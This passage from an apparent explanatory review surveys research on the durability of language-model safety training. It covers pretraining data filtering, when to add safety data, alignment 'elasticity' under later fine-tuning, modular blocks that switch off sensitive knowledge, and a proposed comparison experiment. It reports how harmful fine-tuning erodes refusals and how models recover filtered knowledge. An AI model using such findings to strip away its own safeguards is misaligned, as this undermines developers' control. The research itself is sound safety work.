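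Removing harmful text from pretraining data has mixed results. The 2025 international report cites evidence that filtering out harmful topics prevents misuse more robustly than later fixes. Li and colleagues tested filtering in an artificial medical world where the only forbidden act is telling someone which drug causes a given injury. But models that never saw such statements could still infer them from harmless ones about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, they answered 43% of the forbidden questions. Removing every mention of an injury nearly eliminated these answers but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. Filtering probably works best on specialised knowledge that a model can't infer from the rest of its data.

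Timing matters as well. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They started with safe text only, then at different points added example refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers. Under ordinary sampling, the base models that received this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, presumably because it had never learned what to avoid. Average ability varied only between 35.6% and 37.2%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to the usual pretraining mix, also reports only a marginal effect on general abilities and describes the method as a complement to post-training.

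None of this helps the company by Monday, because nobody repeats pretraining to change one policy. A model that has practised judging its own text might need fewer new examples to learn about forged certificates, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. Deep integration could even make the change harder, because if safety couldn't be separated from general ability, any adjustment to it could affect everything else, and the company would have more to retest.

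### Why tuned models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theoretical reason to start early. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and ask what happens when a small new dataset disturbs it. The fit to each older dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

(rate of loss for alignment data) / (rate of loss for pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of alignment data)

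If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, further fine-tuning makes the model lose its alignment roughly 10,000 times as fast as it loses what it learned in pretraining, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more when they are pulled.

They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The early decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In another experiment, they saved models at several points during fine-tuning and trained each on the outputs of a neighbouring one. Returning a model to an earlier state was easier than moving it forward. On one set of ordinary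 instructions, Llama-2-7B had a training loss of 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. On safety data the gap was much smaller, 0.273 against 0.281.

A weakness of the theory is that it assumes the model learns from all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning doesn't revisit the pretraining data. The later model's extra training on that kind of text could also explain the results of the experiment with saved models, since it could lower that model's loss whatever direction the training takes.

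The results of Li and colleagues only partly fit the elasticity theory. As it predicts, safety labels learned in both stages lasted longer under harmful fine-tuning than those learned in post-training alone. But the theory also predicts that a habit trained over 100 billion tokens should survive a much smaller round of ordinary post-training, and this one didn't. Before post-training, the labels had reduced harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. After post-training without labels, the model was at least as vulnerable as one that had never seen them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between documents and conversations. If so, the amount of data matters less than whether the training covers the situations where the habit is needed.

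### A module made during pretraining

A module can also be built during pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds several small blocks to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology text always updates the virology block, but updates the shared weights only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in its own block, which an operator can later switch off.

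They tested GRAM on models with 800 million parameters, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared it with five separate filtered models, each trained without some of these subjects. In a single training run, GRAM came close to matching them in what it kept and what it removed. A small amount of fine-tuning didn't restore the removed knowledge much more easily than it did in the filtered models. An operator could also gradually turn up a subject's block, which restored that knowledge without changing general performance and so comes close to passing the test of independent adjustment.

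LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in the basic comparison. But activating several adapters at once lowered performance, whereas GRAM's blocks combined without loss. LoRA also did worse when half of the training texts had no subject label. Roland and colleagues measured the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match each method's skill at a removed subject, so lower is better. It was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering.

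GRAM controls what a model knows, not how it behaves, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation. They also accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap heavily. A company could quickly switch off a block of dangerous virology knowledge, but it would have no block to remove if its model forged medical certificates, because that takes only ordinary writing skills.

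### Thinness as a product of current training

Thinness may reflect only the data and objectives that developers currently use, but all three arguments so far assume that it is a lasting property of safety fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues describe the change to the first few tokens as a shortcut that existing methods exploit, and they showed that training on different examples extends the change to later tokens. The theorem from Lyu and colleagues also supports this possibility, because it covers only training data in which every reply continues as it began, which excludes examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal.

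Bach and colleagues disagree. They attribute the weakness at later tokens to limitations "inherent to autoregressive training", whichever alignment method a developer uses. If they are right, new data won't remove the weakness. The success of recovery training suggests the limitation isn't absolute, but it may still be hard to overcome. Li and colleagues included recovery examples in their post-training data, and without safety labels their small model still gave harmful replies 64% of the time once a harmful answer had begun.

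If fine-tuning doesn't have to be thin, its thinness is a poor guide to design. A developer could use the same examples to deepen an integrated model's alignment or to train a module. Thinness does show that a small component can be enough for plain refusals, but a larger one might work better.

The company would then choose on practical grounds, such as how quickly it can make the change, which tests it has to repeat and who could undo it. If the company hosts the model itself and has a week to act, these grounds favour rewriting a filter's policy now and adding the new examples to the next full round of training. This advice would be the same even if safety fine-tuning changed every token of every reply.

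### An experiment to decide between them

A direct comparison between a module and a monolithic tune with the same resources is missing. Both should start from the same model, use the same examples, training objective and amount of computation, and train the same number of parameters, say 10 million. The module would keep its parameters in a separate component attached to a frozen model, while the monolithic version would adjust 10 million of the original weights, wherever they are most useful. An ordinary full fine-tune could be a further comparison, since many developers use one now.

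A test comparing modular and integrated designs would need a module that is separate while the model runs, not just on disk. Merging a LoRA adapter into the original weights gives the same model as loading the adapter from its own file, so comparing those two would not test the difference between the designs. The modular and integrated versions should also refuse about the same share of plainly harmful requests before testing. Otherwise, the one with weaker safety training might look more separable only because training had changed it less.

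| Test | What to do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Train both versions on new coding tasks, then take out the module or subtract the original safety change | Whether refusals stop and the new coding skill remains |
| Protection | Fine-tune both on harmless data, then on harmful data | How many refusals survive each step |
| Transfer | Add the module or the safety change to another model with the same base | Refusals and general ability in that model |
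| Independent adjustment | Vary the strength from zero to above normal | Harmful requests refused, harmless requests refused and general ability |

Without the extra coding step, the removal test would only restore the original model.

If the module matched the monolithic version on difficult requests that call for partial help, and did better on these four tests, that would support the claim that a module has no disadvantage. If the monolithic version gave better partial help, then entanglement probably helps. Repeating the experiment on a model pretrained with safety labels would show whether early integration makes either version more durable, and repeating it with and without recovery examples would show how much the answer depends on current training data.

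Researchers could also measure how much retesting a module saves in a case like the company's. After the first round of training, they could give each version the same few hundred examples of one new policy and count how many unrelated behaviours change. The test should include several policy changes in a row, because the patches that Arif and colleagues built worked well alone but interfered with each other when combined.
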